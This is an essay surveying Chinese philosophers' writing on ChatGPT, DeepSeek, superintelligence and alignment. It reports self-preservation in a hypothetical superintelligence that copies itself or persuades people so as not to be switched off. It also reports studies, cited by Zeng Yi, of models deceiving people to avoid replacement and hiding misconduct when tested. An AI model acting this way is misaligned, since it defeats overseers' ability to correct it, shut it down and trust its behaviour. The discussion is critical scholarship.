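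Xu thinks hiding is as useful as showing. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, aliens who can see each other's thoughts have far more advanced science than humans. Xu argues that such a society would never become so advanced. Workers would be overwhelmed by irrelevant information about their colleagues, and no inventor could prove a theft if everyone could see everyone else's ideas.

Scientists' publications are also faces in this sense. They present the findings, leave out the author's private life, and show readers whom to credit or blame. A search engine keeps these faces visible because it leads readers to a particular article in a particular journal. ChatGPT blends many people's writing into one answer, and Xu complained that it could not identify exactly where the answer came from. Readers could not trace a mistake to its source, and the people who had supplied the knowledge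 disappeared from view. Xu thought that users would lose their individuality too, and imagined a king who makes all his subjects order takeaway meals, so that they no longer have to cook and the kingdom soon has no memorable chefs.

The complaint about tracing is the best part of the article. Chatbots that search the web can now link to their sources, but the links don't identify the people whose work the model was trained on. Xu's larger conclusion, that ChatGPT would slow down science as a whole, is much weaker. It relies on the idea that many inventions come from a few gifted people working without society's support. One of Xu's examples is Jack Kilby's integrated circuit, but Kilby invented it while working for Texas Instruments. The protein predictions and proofs that Zhang mentions also count against a general slowdown.

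Two months later, in another journal, Xu Yingjin's *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023) denied that ChatGPT was a real scientific advance. Xu called it a combination of the old chatbot and deep learning that owed part of its success to heavy investment in human-labelled text. Xu compared its training to a foreigner learning kung fu at the Shaolin temple without knowing any Chinese. The pupil tries a movement, sees whether the master smiles or scolds, and guesses again. This method is clumsy, but it works for a computer because a computer can guess so quickly. Since the trainers reward what most people accept, Xu thought ChatGPT would repeat average opinion, and that a ChatGPT in Ptolemy's time would always have judged Copernicus wrong. The two articles are compatible, because a technology can do a lot of damage without being original.

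Xu also tested ChatGPT on 17 February 2023 by asking it to write the last conversation between Caesar and Brutus. In the first attempt, Brutus hopes that Caesar's soul will find peace in heaven, an anachronism because Brutus lived before Christianity. Xu then supplied a rivalry over a woman, hoping for a Brutus who disguises jealousy as politics, even from himself. ChatGPT's Brutus instead openly announces that his love matters more than the state. Xu wrote a better version and predicted that future systems would also fail, because their training on short passages would keep them from connecting distant parts of a long novel. That reason no longer holds, since current models can process a whole novel at once. The experiment was also very small, and Xu both wrote the competing version and judged the results.

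Later in 2023 Xu was more welcoming of ChatGPT. In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT*, Xu Yingjin (2023) still held that it could hardly avoid making things up, because it only imitates human knowledge statistically and so cannot clearly distinguish knowing from not knowing. But Xu thought scholars who understood this could use it to make their research much more efficient, and even to help them plan it. This view is hard to reconcile with the February prediction about the pace of science, though it doesn't affect the complaint about credit.

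The question of credit remains open. Zhang's list of risks to journals includes the unclear copyright status of training data and disputes over who owns what AI generates. Many journals don't accept chatbots as authors, so readers at least know who is responsible for a paper's mistakes. But if those people used a model, the paper's references can credit only some of the writers whose work trained it, so Xu's complaint is still partly valid.

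## From 2024 to 2026: later AI articles and their place in Chinese discussion of AI risk

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American models at much lower cost. On 21 February the editors of *Exploration and Free Views* held a seminar called "DeepSeek: China's Moment in Artificial Intelligence?", and in March they printed a roundtable by nine contributors.

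Judging by the issue's English summary, some of the nine disagreed. Chen Xiaoping wanted researchers to respect the differences between machine and human intelligence and to make sure that people can control AI. Cai Hengjin wanted more research on human consciousness to help people develop machine consciousness and so achieve superintelligence. Shao Yilei called the price war over AI models one of the most important bloodless wars in history, while Ren Jiantao warned against treating competition between China and the United States as a zero-sum game. Wu Guanjun returned to the question of 2023, arguing that people must rethink their subjectivity as AI becomes autonomous and creative.

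The same issue had a second roundtable, on "new labour", from a September 2024 seminar. Its subjects included generative AI and jobs, which had been Jiang Xiaoyuan's starting point in 2017.

### Wang Xingfu returns to the fuse

Wang Xingfu's contribution to the DeepSeek roundtable, *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025), is half celebration and half warning. He divides the history of AI into three ages. In the first, people make the decisions and AI assists them, for example by analysing medical scans. In the second, which was just beginning, people set a goal and an AI agent plans and carries out the work. In the third, AI roughly matches human abilities in all areas and does most of people's work. The view of AI as a tool fits the first age well but becomes harder to apply in each later one.

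Wang praises DeepSeek for opening its model to everyone, lowering prices and saving electricity. He also likes that R1 prints its reasoning before it answers, which he thinks has partly removed the mystery of the "black box". This is a change from 2023, when he dreaded GPT because it was opaque. But the printed reasoning is also generated text, and it can leave out what determined the answer.

Wang begins his warning with politics, comparing the years of American dominance in AI to the Roman peace and the period after DeepSeek to China's Warring States. He fears that politicians and technology oligarchs will use AI to impose more brutal authoritarian rule. He writes that however barbarous a society became, there was still hope of change as long as nature distributed intelligence at random, rulers eventually died and people talked to one another. This implies that AI might remove these limits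 on power.

Wang comes close to saying that no ruling party should have powerful AI, an argument that the four principles would exclude. He writes about rulers in general and names only one current leader, Donald Trump, leaving Chinese readers to decide how far the argument extends.

Wang also fears that AI could destroy or enslave humanity. He relies mainly on Geoffrey Hinton and credits him with the remark that people have palaeolithic brains, medieval institutions and godlike technology (the biologist E. O. Wilson said it first). He then compares developing AI to raising a tiger cub, and writes that people must make sure it cannot kill them when it grows up. Jiang had used the same comparison in Shanghai in 2017, but Wang does not mention him or any other contributor to the roundtable.

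Less convincingly, Wang likens a dispute between two Western movements to the contest between capitalism and socialism. Effective accelerationists want as few restrictions on technology as possible, while effective altruists, in his account, want safety measures, regulation and global cooperation. But a socialist state can race to build AI, and many people who want strict regulation of AI accept markets. The comparison still lets him present caution as the socialist choice, which may be useful in a Chinese journal.

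In 2023 Wang was willing to choose case by case between cutting the fuse, as Walter Benjamin put it, and redesigning the technology, as Andrew Feenberg proposed. By 2025 he had dropped the second option. He argues that people should improve the uses of AI instead of pursuing superintelligence, and that protecting human survival must be an absolute command.

The opening of AI that Wang celebrates in the first half of the essay makes the proposals in the second half harder to carry out. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so open release removes one way of cutting the fuse. Competing states also need an agreement to stop, whereas a monopolist can stop by itself. Wang regrets that international governance has not kept up, and that competition and development pushed safety aside at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. But he does not consider whether the opening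 of AI is part of the reason.

### Yang Qingfeng's broken path

Anyone who wants to stop AI development before superintelligence also needs to know whether there will be some warning. That depends partly on how AI develops, the subject of Yang Qingfeng's 2025 article in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学). Yang compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. Yang rejects the view that it is a ladder whose rungs include programmable computers, machine learning and deep learning, with general intelligence and superintelligence further up.

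Yang finds three kinds of crack. The first is technical, the change from tool to agent. The second is philosophical and comes when an agent becomes a knower in its own right. The third is "ontological", meaning it concerns what kinds of being exist and whether humans will survive.

For the first crack, Yang cites RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls robots and was trained on internet images and text as well as robot movements. It can choose an object to use as an improvised hammer, a task its robot training did not cover. Yang sees a degree of subjectivity in such abilities, and a possible route to machine consciousness. Choosing a rock as a hammer shows that the system can apply what it has learned to a new case, but not that it has desires or conscious experience.

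The second reason to think that something new could appear concerns experience. Yang argues that a language model stores information without truly remembering it, so it lacks the usual human path from memory through reasoning to knowledge. But a machine that learned directly from its surroundings, or from dealing with other species, might come to know things that human bodily experience could not have taught it. This is a better reason than RT-2 because it doesn't require consciousness.

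For the third, Yang starts from Zhao Tingyang's idea of an "upgrade of being", in which an invention opens up a new possible world. Superintelligence would go further, in a "leap of being". Yang takes the phrase from Søren Kierkegaard's leap of faith, which Abraham made when he was ready to sacrifice his son at God's command. Yang writes that people trust today's AI conditionally, but that any trust in a superintelligence might have to be unconditional.

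Yang's own thought experiment counts against this alarming conclusion. Yang imagines that a superintelligence might respond to people trying to switch it off by freezing in fear, copying itself elsewhere, or talking them out of it. The last two responses are strong reasons not to trust it. Yang hopes for a machine that would treat humanity as its highest purpose and switch itself off when asked, and prefers this to Zhao's built-in self-destruct program, which might fail. But people who could reliably build such a machine would already have solved most of the problem.

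A steady process can also produce a sudden change, as when water gradually heats and then boils. So Yang can be right that an agent differs in kind from a tool while the ladder's defenders are right that computing power and test scores rise smoothly. For safety, the important question is whether anyone could tell from these measurements that the change was near. Yang does not try to answer this question, and describes the article as philosophical speculation about future possibilities.

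In April 2025 a team led by Yang released *超级智能：少数派报告* ("ASI: Minority Report") at Fudan University. It urged people to treat superintelligence as an approaching reality, and conceded that this was still a minority view. Some scholars call superintelligence new rhetoric or entertainment. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), Yang grants that they have noticed a real danger in how industry and the media talk about it, but thinks dwelling on this distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence. Both sides could be right, since a company can exaggerate a technology that later turns out to be dangerous.

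### Sun Xiangchen's artificial colleague

Sun Xiangchen, another Fudan philosopher, is more interested in working with AI than in predicting its future. He published *哲学 AI* (2026) in *Academic Monthly* with Jia Zihan and Zhang Qi. Zhang is president of Microsoft AI Asia, and Jia was an intern there.

Sun and colleagues complain that philosophers keep drawing lines between people and machines that engineers then cross. AlphaGo crossed the line of intuitive judgement, and image generators crossed the line of artistic creation. The line between people and animals lasted longer because species change slowly. This is a fair criticism of anyone who defines humanity by what machines can't yet do. It doesn't apply to Liu Yong'an, who drew the line at conscious experience, because nothing a machine does could show that it is conscious.

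Sun and colleagues want philosophers to help design AI as well as comment on it. One of their examples is "temperature", a setting that controls how readily a language model chooses less likely words. If two words have chances of 80 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1, the chances become about 94 and 6 per cent at 0.5, and about 67 and 33 per cent at 2. They argue that philosophers must be imaginative and rigorous in the same piece of work, while a single temperature setting forces a choice between the two. But a user can generate ideas at a high temperature and check them at a low one, much as a philosopher has an idea first and then looks for flaws in it.

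They also thought that AI agents would need dialectical thinking, which treats contradictions as part of how things develop, to cope with changing situations. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so lacking it has held them back less than the authors expected.

The most original part of the article is an experiment in which Microsoft's team built two agents, one from Sun's writings and the other from those of a well-known American philosopher who is not named. The agents debated the individual and the family, a subject on which the two philosophers differ widely but had never debated each other. In the earliest version, the agents kept returning to the same points. After several rounds of adjustment and a change to a newer model, they responded to each other's arguments, and Sun's agent accepted that families are partly a social construction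 but maintained that kinship is more than a performance. Sun was willing to accept this as his own position, although he would have reached it differently. The agent also used a phrase it had found online, "a rooted freedom", which Sun thought fitted his theory.

This is weak evidence. Sun judged his own agent, the company that built the tool helped write the article, and the authors do not report what the American philosopher thought of the other agent. They admit that they cannot easily tell whether a new idea is a real development of Sun's thought or a hallucination, but say that a hallucination can still be useful if its logic holds. That is reasonable if a philosopher will examine the suggestions, but riskier for a student who wants to know what Sun believes.

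Sun and colleagues say that such an agent is already more than a tool and resembles a friend in a partnership of two subjects. They ask who owns its ideas and who is responsible for what it writes, but answer neither question. If the agent were fully a subject, it could bear some of the responsibility itself. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a program can be stimulating to argue with. The agent also complicates Xu Yingjin's 2023 complaint about credit, because it draws on a known author but may attribute to him things he never thought.

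The authors recognise that AI carries enormous risks and say that aligning it with human values falls far short of containing them. They suggest that coexisting with AI may be the only way out, and note that ancient people shared decisions with higher powers when they consulted Shang dynasty diviners or Greek oracles. But human priests interpreted those oracles, and the oracles could not carry out plans of their own.

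### Alignment, control and the word *anquan*

Many Chinese scholars have asked whether alignment is the right aim. Xia Yonghong (2025), in *人工智能伦理治理范式*, doubts that engineers can write complex human values into a machine that lacks common sense. Xia would rather build AI that learns from acting in the world and forms its own values, but admits that those values might be hostile and put human survival at risk. Xia therefore proposes "value symbiosis" between people and machines. But Xia's remedy for poor alignment would itself create the independent values that people would have to live with.

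Sun Kaiqi (2026), writing in the same journal as Xia, also wants to govern AI by balancing human and machine subjects. Sun's funding included a Ministry of Education grant for research that draws on Xi Jinping's thought on culture, so treating AI as a subject is evidently compatible with official support. In contrast, *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* (Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi, 2025) denies on humanist grounds that generative AI can be a subject or have the dignity of a person.

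Xu Yingjin has moved from films and faces to a more basic problem, which is that people disagree about which values AI should align with. In *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, he wants AI to preserve the harmless preconceptions that make cultures different and to filter out harmful bias. He defines a bias as a preconception that someone keeps even when faced with striking counterexamples. The definition is neat because it depends on how a system handles evidence, so nobody has to list forbidden opinions. But it would miss a harmful belief if its holder had never faced a counterexample.

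Fear of losing control also appears in the mainstream press. In an interview with the newspaper commentator Peng Fei, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls failed alignment and loss of control the central risks of superintelligence. Zeng points to research in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they recognised a test. Zeng argues that a small mismatch between a machine's goals and human values could become a catastrophe as the machine grew more capable. The philosophers' essays mostly lack such evidence about actual models, though the evidence comes from tests and does not show that a superintelligence would behave the same way.

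Zeng also directs a Beijing institute whose Chinese name includes *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security", and whose English name uses "safety". "National *anquan*" is usually translated as "national security" and can refer to foreign threats or threats to the state. When Wang Xingfu regrets that *anquan* was marginal at the Paris summit, he means "safety", since the summit series began in Britain in 2023 under that name. When he says the world has no adequate *anquan* system for AI, he could mean either, and he soon turns to nuclear war.

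If a translator always writes "safety", an article about hackers or foreign rivals can seem to be about runaway machines. Always using "security" can hide a real fear of losing control. Narrower terms are a better guide for readers, such as Zeng's *shikong* (失控), loss of control, and *duiqi* (对齐), alignment.

There is little sign that the journal has shaped this wider discussion. Sun Xiangchen and colleagues do not cite it in their notes, although the same federation publishes both journals. Yang takes the idea of an "upgrade of being" from Zhao Tingyang and Wang Tian'en, who also took part in the earlier debate largely outside the journal. Yang's later Fudan report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), prepared for a forum at the World AI Conference in July, lists Duan Weiwen among its expert advisers, alongside Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which works on technical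 standards. Philosophers can use such reports to reach people who help write the rules for AI, but this connection was made through Fudan and is not evidence that the journal has influenced policy.
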